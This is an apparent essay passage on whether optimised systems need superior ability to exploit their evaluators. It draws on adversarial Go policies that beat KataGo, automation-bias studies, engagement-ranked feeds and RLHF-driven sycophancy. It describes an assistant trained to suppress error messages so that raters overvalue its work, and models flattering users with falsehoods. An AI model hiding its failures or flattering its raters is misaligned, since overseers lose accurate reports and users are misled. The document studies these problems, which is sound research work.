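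This part of the model favours the no-gap view. The agent neglects unmeasured qualities whatever its capability, and the model includes no comparison between the agent's intelligence and the evaluator's. The paper also proves that as an agent gains tools, the share of qualities that evaluation covers falls towards zero if the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. This happens even if the evaluators are as able as before, because tools can interact in pairs, and ten tools have 45 possible interactions while a hundred have 4,950.

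In the paper's model, distortion comes from leaving qualities out of the score or weighting them wrongly, and a more capable evaluator might still do less of both. According to the paper, even an evaluator that considers the whole output covers only one dimension, because it gives the agent a single score. That claim is too strong. The overseer's own objective in the model is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an evaluator whose score equalled that sum would cause no distortion.

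The model's conjecture about the Campbell regime, in which agents make their outputs harder to assess, favours the gap view. The paper proposes that this regime begins only above a capability threshold, B*. The reasoning is that as an agent becomes more capable, each further improvement in quality brings a smaller reward, while the benefit of weakening the evaluation grows. Past the threshold, a more capable agent could leave the overseer worse off. This problem would differ from neglect because the agent would be undermining the overseer's ability to notice an exploit and repair the test.

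The paper acknowledges that its conjecture assumes an evaluation covers less as the agent becomes more capable, which is plausible but not certain, and that the argument for a threshold depends on mathematical conditions it does not verify in general. The threshold, B*, is a level of the agent's own capability rather than its lead over the evaluator. The capability gap enters only through the informal argument that more capable agents produce more complex outputs, which are harder for a fixed evaluator to assess. A better evaluator might raise the threshold, but the model does not specify by how much, so it gives no reason to expect the threshold at the point where the agent overtakes its evaluator. An agent could reach the threshold before that point if obscure outputs are easy to produce, since even a mediocre system can answer a one-line question with forty pages that nobody has time to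 check.

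## The case that local weakness matters more than overall ability

A reader who has ten minutes to check a forty-page answer may misjudge it, even if she could have written a better one herself. On the middle view, overall ability is therefore the wrong thing to compare. An evaluator's verdict on a particular output depends on factors such as what she knows about the subject, how much of the evidence she can see and how long she can look.

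People who hold this view agree that selection can find a weakness without any understanding of it. They also agree that ability protects an evaluator, but only when she applies it to the output she is judging. They expect exploitation to depend on the errors she makes on the kinds of output the policy produces, so a generally more capable evaluator helps only if she makes fewer of those errors.

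### Where local weaknesses come from

Haste is the most familiar cause of local weakness, though it does not always make mistakes more frequent. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 trained experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with advice from an AI system. In about 7% of assessments, experts abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one. Time pressure did not raise this rate, but it appeared to make experts rely more heavily on the bad advice, so their estimates got worse.

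Evaluators may also lack knowledge of the domain. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience helped much more when a suggestion was wrong, but even the very experienced readers got most of those mammograms wrong.

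Sometimes the evaluator cannot see the relevant facts. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT users who rate an answer without seeing the web pages the model consulted. A user who knows the subject well might still miss that the answer misreports its source.

Evaluators also run out of attention when there is too much to check. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that HELM, a well-known suite of tests for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. Greater skill at designing tests would not by itself have closed that gap.

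Finally, an evaluator may rely on the system's own reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that showing clinicians the reasons for an AI's advice does not consistently stop them from accepting bad advice and can make them trust it more. Someone who checks an argument line by line may agree with every line and still miss a possibility it left out. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so these weaknesses can make each other worse.

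### A weak Go player that beats the strongest programs

The clearest evidence that local weakness is separate from overall ability comes from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

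KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move. The researchers estimate that with 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

The adversary started with a random network and learned by playing against fixed copies of KataGo. It first faced early, weak versions, then stronger ones and finally versions that searched more. When planning a move, it could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's parameters. It trained only on its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

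The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers added a rule that blocked this trick and trained a second adversary, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before it lost the ring.

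The second adversary also beat KataGo without the added rule:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With the rule in place, the adversary still won 95.7% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Yet human amateurs beat both adversaries. The researchers looked for this pattern because an adversary that beat everyone might simply be a better Go player. Searching beyond 600 visits per move did not improve the second adversary's results, so it did not win by calculating further ahead. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the ring trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

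Overall ability offered some protection, as the falling win rates in the table show. But KataGo still lost most of its games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

KataGo is an opponent rather than an evaluator, but it has to evaluate positions to play, and those evaluations failed. The adversary had the advantages of extensive practice and an opponent that never adapted, but so does a policy trained against a frozen judge. The Go result is therefore evidence against the claim that an exploiter needs greater overall ability, but it does not show that an exploiter could succeed without a long search.

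### What later defences achieved

The KataGo team responded by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the ring trick was under way. The updated KataGo almost always beat the original adversary. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47% of games against the updated program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, including KataGo's continuing practice on ring positions. A new adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, where KataGo still plays above human level, by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. Another adversary used a larger ring to win 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even at 65,536 visits.

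For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The resulting program lost few games to the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits. The defence had some effect, since that adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, but the last adversary from the nine rounds won 42% even at 65,536 visits. The third defence used a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's original design was at fault. The new program lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it.

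These results count against the view that an overseer can fix any exploit she understands. Human players can easily defend against the ring trick and teach novices to do the same. The researchers understood it well enough to build thousands of training games around it, and KataGo still lost to variants that looked almost the same to people. Protecting against any one fixed attack took little compute, though, and the defences generally increased the compute needed for new attacks. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a much larger collection of attacks might work.

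### Raters who see only part of what happened

Unlike KataGo, which could see the whole board, the raters studied by Lang and colleagues see only part of what happens, and the paper shows that training can then reward a system for hiding its failures. In its simplest example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on a graphics card. The rater sees only a log of the results. If the assistant attempts the second installation, it can let any error messages appear in the log or use a command that suppresses them.

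Suppose installing only the drivers is worth 1 point to the rater, and installing both the drivers and CUDA is worth 11. A failed attempt at CUDA lowers the total to −4, or to −5 if the assistant hides the failure. The attempt succeeds half the time, and a success looks the same in the log whichever command the assistant used.

If the assistant hides a failure, the log shows only that the drivers were installed, just as it would if the assistant had stopped there. A rater who considers the two explanations equally likely values this log at −2, the average of −5 and 1.

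| Assistant's policy | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt CUDA openly | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−4) = 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt it and hide any failure | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−5) = 3.0 | ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5 |

Training on these ratings favours hiding failures, although the rater would prefer the open policy if she could see everything. Training would favour openness only if she estimated the chance of a hidden failure at more than five in six.

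The rater may be a far better programmer than the assistant, and her reasoning is sound given what she believes, but she is wrong about the assistant's habits. If it always attempts the installation and hides failures, a log that mentions only the drivers always means a hidden failure. Lang and colleagues show that a perfect reasoner who knew the assistant's exact policy would judge its average performance correctly, but they call this case unrealistic.

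More suspicion does not always help. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the rater thinks there is a 90% chance that a log mentioning only the drivers conceals a failure. The best policy is to install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1 point, but this rater values it at −4.4. The rater correctly values an open attempt at −2.5, so training favours an attempt that will probably fail, to prove that the assistant is hiding nothing. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification* and the hiding in the first case *deceptive inflation*. They prove that if training on such ratings picks a suboptimal policy over a truly optimal one that the rater undervalues, the policy it picks must show at least one of the two. Neither definition requires the system to intend to deceive.

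In tests with a simulated rater, Lang and colleagues adjusted the training to account for exactly what the rater could see and what it believed. The system then learned the best policy in three of four settings where ordinary training had failed, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth setting, the ratings still did not contain enough information to identify what the rater wanted.

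### Evaluators who don't know every task that matters

An evaluator can also see every result and still test the wrong things. Truong and colleagues, at Stanford and Harvard, model an evaluator who cares about performance on every task that matters to society but knows of only some of those tasks. A developer, who may know of others, then builds the AI system that will score best on the evaluation.

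If the evaluator publishes a fixed set of tests, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set can guarantee the best result for society while some tasks remain unknown to the evaluator. Their proof adds a very important untested task on which a different model would do best. It doesn't depend on how intelligent the developer or evaluator is, but it shows only that such a case can arise.

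Their remedy is to keep the tests private and pick one at random. The developer must then prepare for every task the evaluator might use, and may prepare for some the evaluator has never thought of. If scores run from 0 to 1, society's loss is at most four times the distance between the developer's guess about the tests and the tasks' true importance. The distance is 0 if the two match and 1 if they have nothing in common. The guarantee is loose because a distance of 0.25 already allows the largest possible loss. The method also requires the developer to overestimate the evaluator. A developer who correctly guessed which tasks the evaluator knew would have no reason to prepare for the rest, and nobody would prepare for tasks that neither side had imagined.

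Private tests also lose their value as developers see the results. Truong and colleagues ran simulations based on 48 AI systems' results on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The simulated evaluator knew 90 of 400 tasks, and those 90 covered only four of the eight underlying skills. Over the rounds, the developer learned what the evaluator tended to test and specialised in it. When the evaluator kept finding and filling gaps in its tests, the loss rose at first and then fell. Revealing more tasks per round made scores less noisy but sped up the developer's learning.

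### Experts who accepted errors they could have caught

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan as the evaluators. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each of the 44 participants had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received the recommendations unchanged. The researchers inserted deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for the other group. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted the AI.

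*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given flawed advice got their first-choice diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

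These were trained doctors who knew that AI makes mistakes and were free to ignore its advice. But the comparison group received correct AI advice, and no group worked without AI. Some of the difference may therefore come from the help the comparison group received, rather than from errors the other group would have avoided without AI.

The pathology experiment provides more direct evidence, because the experts made an estimate before they saw the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which appears to analyse the same experiment as Rosbach and colleagues, counted how often experts changed their answer to match the AI's on whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of the sample. They did so in 67 of 560 assessments. In 29 of these, the change corrected a mistake, but in the other 38 it replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The 7% figure comes from those 38, and it understates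 the risk because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong.

The experts needed no further knowledge to reject those 38 pieces of advice, since they had already reached the right answer. Some may have guessed it, because a guess has a fair chance of falling on the right side of a threshold. The researchers also did not train the AI on the experts' approval, so the study shows a weakness that training could exploit but does not show that training would exploit it.

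### Whether a "local gap" explains anything

Those who think exploitation requires a capability gap can reply that the adversary was better than KataGo at ring positions, and that the assistant knew more than the rater about the installation. Each of these cases would then involve a capability gap, but a local one.

But this reply is available whatever happens. If the exploit is the only evidence of a local gap, the claim that exploitation requires such a gap is again true by definition. The middle view has the same problem if its supporters discover each weakness only by noticing that a system has exploited it, because saying that the evaluator was weak at that point then only restates that she failed.

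Both claims can be tested with an independent measure of the evaluator's ability. For evaluators that judge answers, the simplest is solve accuracy, the share of problems they solve on their own. Suppose a judge approves 15 wrong answers. Researchers then give it the same problems without the policy's answers, and it solves ten of them. The judge's inability to solve the problem might explain the other five errors, but not those ten. They must come from how the judge checks an answer, or from the influence of the answer itself.

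The test gives different results for the cases here. The pathologists' first estimates are a human version of solve accuracy, and in 38 assessments they had the right answer before accepting a wrong one, so those errors did not come from a gap in their ability to solve the task. In Go, researchers can set up a ring position and have the program evaluate who is winning. Tseng and colleagues found that the program with the new type of network evaluated such positions incorrectly even on small boards. It lacked the ability to evaluate them, so the idea of a local gap fits the Go case well. The rater who sees only the log lacks information, and she would prefer the open policy if she had the full record.

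Someone who thinks overall ability matters more could answer that a hurried or overtrusting expert is simply less capable at that moment. Researchers can test this by measuring how often the expert finds the right answer alone under the same time limit. If she still finds it alone but accepts a wrong answer when the AI suggests it, time pressure does not explain her error.

Solve accuracy is of little use for summaries or essays, which have no single right answer. It also has to be measured on the kinds of output that the policy produces. KataGo would have looked almost flawless on a random sample of ordinary Go positions, and as far as the researchers know, no one exploited the ring trick during the three years or so that professionals and enthusiasts used the program.

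## Recommender systems and human attention

The software that orders posts on Facebook or X (formerly Twitter) predicts which ones people will react to, and it can do this without planning, reasoning or holding a conversation. Feeds are therefore a good test of whether a system with no general intelligence can exploit people. The user is the evaluator, since each click, comment or minute of viewing counts as approval, and the company is the overseer. A feed exploits its users if it increases these actions, known as *engagement*, without giving users correspondingly more of what they would want on reflection.

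### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender starts with a pool of candidates, such as recent posts by people the user follows. For each one, a model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely the user is to take various actions. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter predicted ten kinds of action in April 2023, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. A typical system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first. The user's responses to these posts then become training data.

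The weights make a large difference to which posts rank highest. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, describes a point system Facebook introduced in 2018, which gave a like one point, a reaction emoji five and a significant comment thirty. A comment counted the same whether the user was delighted or furious. Suppose a friend's holiday photo has a 20% chance of getting a like from the user and a 0.5% chance of getting a significant comment, while a post insulting a political party has chances of 5% and 3%. The photo scores 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 and the insult scores 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95, so the insult ranks higher.

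### Impulse and considered preference

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

Their model divides the user into two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one is tempting. The reflective self, whose preferences count as the user's real ones, can end the session only when the current item doesn't tempt the impulsive self. Each item tempts the impulsive self with probability p, and after each item the reflective self wants to continue with probability q. While the reflective self still wants to continue, an item is worth v̄ on average, and the same time spent elsewhere is worth W.

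On average, the reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items and gains v̄ − W from each. Temptation then keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W in lost time. This gives two formulas:

- Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- Expected benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

For example, let W be 1 and v̄ be 2:

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Benefit to the user |
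|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More tempting | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more tempting | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| As tempting as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer, but not tempting | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |

Two of these sessions last eight items, but one gives the user four times as much benefit as the other. A platform that observes only session lengths cannot tell them apart. If it keeps making its content more tempting, sessions get longer until the user's benefit reaches zero, and then the user abruptly stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation varies, the longest sessions always leave the user with no benefit. The platform in their model aims to make users happy but mistakes their behaviour for their preferences.

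Temptation can benefit the user if tempting items are also more valuable. When v̄ is 2 + p in the example, the benefit rises from 5 to about 6.5 before it starts to fall. In the model, the user is never worse off on average than if the platform did not exist, because the reflective self foresees how a visit will go and stays away if it expects to lose. This limit on harm does not apply to people who misjudge how long they will scroll.

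### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement and considered preference diverge in practice. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and compared them with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed together. Comparing the two sets accounts for people's own choices about whom to follow. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but users might already have been following emotional people.

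The tweets the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 standard deviations more hostility to the other political side. They made readers 0.27 standard deviations angrier and led them to think worse of their political opponents. Among political tweets, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

For each tweet, participants also said whether they wanted to see others like it. Compared with tweets in the chronological feed, they rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but its political choices lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. So for political tweets, ranking by engagement appears to have increased attention while giving people less of what they said they wanted.

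People's stated preferences are also an imperfect gold label. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by participants' stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell. Hostile tweets also became less common, but almost entirely because fewer were hostile towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with a larger pool might do better. Their participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the audit covered only one point in time.

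### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook introduced its new points to encourage what it called "meaningful social interactions". In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said that the change would improve users' well-being and that he expected people to spend less time on the site. According to the documents that Hagey and Horwitz obtained, the company was also worried because comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017.

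The change largely worked by the company's measures. Time on the platform fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 showed that the number of people using Facebook each day had generally improved. But company data scientists surveyed users repeatedly that summer and found that many thought their feeds had got worse, though one memo reported that people found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

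Publishers and politicians soon noticed what the new system rewarded. The head of BuzzFeed complained to Facebook about the success of a divisive post on race, which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. Facebook's researchers reported that one Polish party estimated its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative because of the change. So people of ordinary intelligence did some of the exploiting, by writing what the formula favoured. Even when nobody writes to suit the formula, giving comments extra weight spreads the material that users with more extreme views read, because those users comment more (*Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, 2024).

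A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed, which is true but doesn't answer the narrower claim about what the feed promoted. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates that the political share of posts users could have seen rose by 15.5% in the first year after the change and by 22.1% by the fourth. The share rose because non-political posts from pages disappeared, while the number of political posts barely changed. The study counted posts published by the pages users followed, not posts that appeared in their feeds, and compared the result with a statistical forecast. The paper presents this as evidence of the direction of the effect rather than its exact size.

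### Experiments on attitudes

The largest early experiments found no effect of social media feeds on users' politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. According to the summary in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review, describes two related experiments on Meta's platforms, one that showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources and one that showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither reduced polarized opinions.

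Gauthier and colleagues suspected that turning off a feed-ranking algorithm might not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement and made users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Switching the other way had no significant effect on political attitudes. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed after the switch. Neither switch affected party loyalty, hostility between parties or well-being.

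In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to move antidemocratic and hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for a week. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but the researchers found no lasting effect on emotions.

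In the same experiment, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This complicates the usual account of why feeds promote hostility, because ranking by engagement might spread hostile posts partly by favouring politics in general. Making hostile posts more or less common also had no measurable effect on how much people used X.

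*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. Together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between parties by about 0.03 standard deviations, a very small effect. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms and no change in well-being. The browser extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones.

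These results are evidence against large, quick effects of ranking on political attitudes in adults. They are weaker evidence about exploitation, because a feed can waste an hour of someone's evening without changing their vote. The 2020 experiment found that people engaged less without the ranking, so the ranking held their attention. This doesn't show whether the extra time was worthwhile, which only some of the experiments examined.

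### How platforms revised their measures

Facebook has changed its proxy several times. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) lists a May 2019 announcement about using surveys to make the feed more personal. In spring 2020, Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts that were likely to attract comments and shares as users passed them on. Hagey and Horwitz report that early tests of this change had reduced the spread of false content. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, which draws on leaked documents, reports that by September 2020 a reaction emoji was worth at most two points, down from five. In August 2021, the company said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content.

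Some revisions had little effect. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* estimates that an earlier attempt to show less politics, in early 2021, reduced the number of political posts by about half a percent and did not change their share. Other fixes stalled because they could reduce engagement. When staff proposed extending the 2020 change to other topics, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but, according to an internal memo, would not launch it if it materially reduced interactions. Facebook's researchers had understood the problem well enough to propose a fix, but the company also wanted the engagement.

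Outside researchers have proposed measures closer to what people want on reflection. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) describes a recommender that takes users' self-control problems into account. *Compass* (2026) tested a tool that asks people to reflect on their preferences while they scroll. In a small study, 49.3% of the posts its users saw matched what they said they wanted more of, compared with 20.3% for people who had to leave the feed to adjust their preferences. One person in the comparison group forgot the controls existed. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely collect stated preferences, which helps explain why engagement remains the main target.

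### Courts and regulators

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction* reports that the jury voted 10–2 on every count and awarded her $6 million, 70% of it from Meta. The jurors concluded that features including infinite scroll, autoplay, beauty filters and algorithmic recommendations were a design defect that made the platforms addictive. Both companies said they would appeal, and Meta argued that nobody can link teenagers' mental health to a single app. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026).

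The case was the first test trial among more than 2,000 lawsuits in California. One day before the verdict, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million. According to IBTimes UK, the jurors found that the company had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden its knowledge that children were being sexually exploited on its platforms. Another US case against Meta went to trial in August 2026, with possible damages of up to $1 trillion according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?*

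The Los Angeles verdict settled only whether one plaintiff had proved her claim, so it doesn't show how a feed affects the average user. It also didn't separate the effects of the ranking algorithm from those of autoplay or beauty filters. The experiments on X found no effect on well-being, but they don't contradict the verdict, because they studied adults over weeks or months, while the plaintiff started using the platforms as a small child and continued for years. The jury also found that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". If that is right, the case partly involved capable people exploiting children, so it is poor evidence that exploiters need not be more capable than the people they exploit.

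Since August 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act has required large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to mental health and children. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) argues that existing rules mostly concern transparency and risk assessment and do not force companies to change designs intended to increase engagement. Other governments have focused on who may use the platforms. Australia has restricted children's use of social media, and in March 2026 the UK was piloting a ban for under-16s, according to The News International's *‘Addictive by design’*.

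### Whether recommenders give people what they want

Defenders of recommenders can point out that people keep coming back, and that almost anyone would prefer a personalised feed to a random one. They can also cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, described in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), in which personalised rankings benefited consumers substantially more than a uniform list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. Participants in the Twitter audit slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall. Milli and colleagues cite studies of YouTube which found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that they were looking for those channels.

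A feed can be far better than random posts and a little better than a chronological list, yet still much worse than what the same users would choose after brief thought. In the numerical example, the user who views eight very tempting items gains 2 compared with staying away, but this is 3 less than she would have gained from less tempting content. A platform that counts items viewed would still record the more tempting content as an improvement. Recommenders can therefore give people much of what they want and still exploit them at the margin. The evidence for exploitation is strongest for political posts on Twitter and much weaker for recommendations in general.

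### Whether narrow superiority is a gap

Someone who thinks exploitation requires a capability gap can argue that recommenders have one. On this view, a system trained on billions of interactions may be useless at everything else, but it predicts and steers its users' attention better than they do, and that is the only skill that matters here. This argument is stronger than inferring a gap from a successful exploit, because companies train recommenders to predict engagement and critics can name the skill in advance. Researchers could measure the skill independently by asking users to forecast their own clicks and comparing those forecasts with the system's, which might well be more accurate.

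In a model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform can exploit a user without understanding her better than she understands herself. The user correctly estimates what a visit will be worth, including the time she will lose to temptation. The platform doesn't know how tempting or valuable its content is and sees only how long people stay. Even so, it can reduce her benefit to zero by choosing whatever lengthens sessions. Its advantage is that it controls what she sees next and can keep adjusting it. Kleinberg and colleagues compare it to a host who can "bioengineer chips with incredible precision". The host can achieve this precision through trial and error.

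Platforms have skilled engineers, but their feeds also change in ways nobody planned. A former Facebook employee told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the 2018 change might backfire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment with a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and adjusted their feeds, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended. The experiment shows a recommender finding a new way to hold attention without anyone at the company having looked for it. Users were not necessarily worse off, since the system may have found things they liked.

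If being better than people at a narrow task counts as a capability gap, many recommenders probably have one, and the claim that exploitation requires a gap can still be true. But the claim then gives overseers much less reassurance. People who feel safe because a system is less intelligent than they are have compared general ability, and a recommender has far less of that than its users.

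## Language models that flatter the people who rate them

Unlike a feed, which selects from posts other people wrote, a chatbot can write whatever its user would like to read. *Sycophancy* is telling people what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests, as when an assistant drops a correct answer because the user objects. People are well known to like agreement, so flattery looks like an easy case of evaluator exploitation. It supports the no-gap view only if the flattering models were no more capable than their raters and the raters' approval caused the flattery.

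### From raters' preferences to a flattering policy

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) trace how a bias in ratings reaches the language model. When a user states something false, some of the model's possible answers agree and others correct the mistake. If raters shown one answer of each kind lean towards the one that agrees, as measured by the average log-odds of their choices, a reward model that fits those choices will on average score agreeing answers higher. Optimisation then multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of optimisation, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

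Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time, and raters prefer agreement to correction in 60% of comparisons. Agreeing answers then score about 0.4 points higher than corrections. The model agrees 27% of the time when β is 1 and about 65% of the time when β is 5.

As optimisation gets stronger, agreement can also fall before it rises. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat a correction 55% of the time, while the rest are so fawning that they lose 99% of the time. Weak optimisation (β = 0.1) mainly removes fawning answers, so the share of agreeing answers drops from 20% to 19.7%. At β = 5, tactful answers have become more common, raising the share to 38%.

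Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user pushed a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several answers, generating more answers made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

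### How often raters prefer an agreeable falsehood

In 2022, Perez and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions from users who first described their own views on politics, philosophy or language research. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), Perez and colleagues found that large models already agreed with the user before any training on human feedback, and that this training neither increased the tendency nor removed it.

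Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five commercial assistants on more realistic tasks. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers then analysed 15,000 human comparisons from a dataset that Anthropic used for training. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater preferred. However, raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points.

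They also wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared persuasive answers that endorsed the misconception with answers that corrected it. Claude 2's preference model, or reward model, rated the false answer above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the false answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it still rated the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also usually preferred the explained correction, but less often for harder misconceptions.

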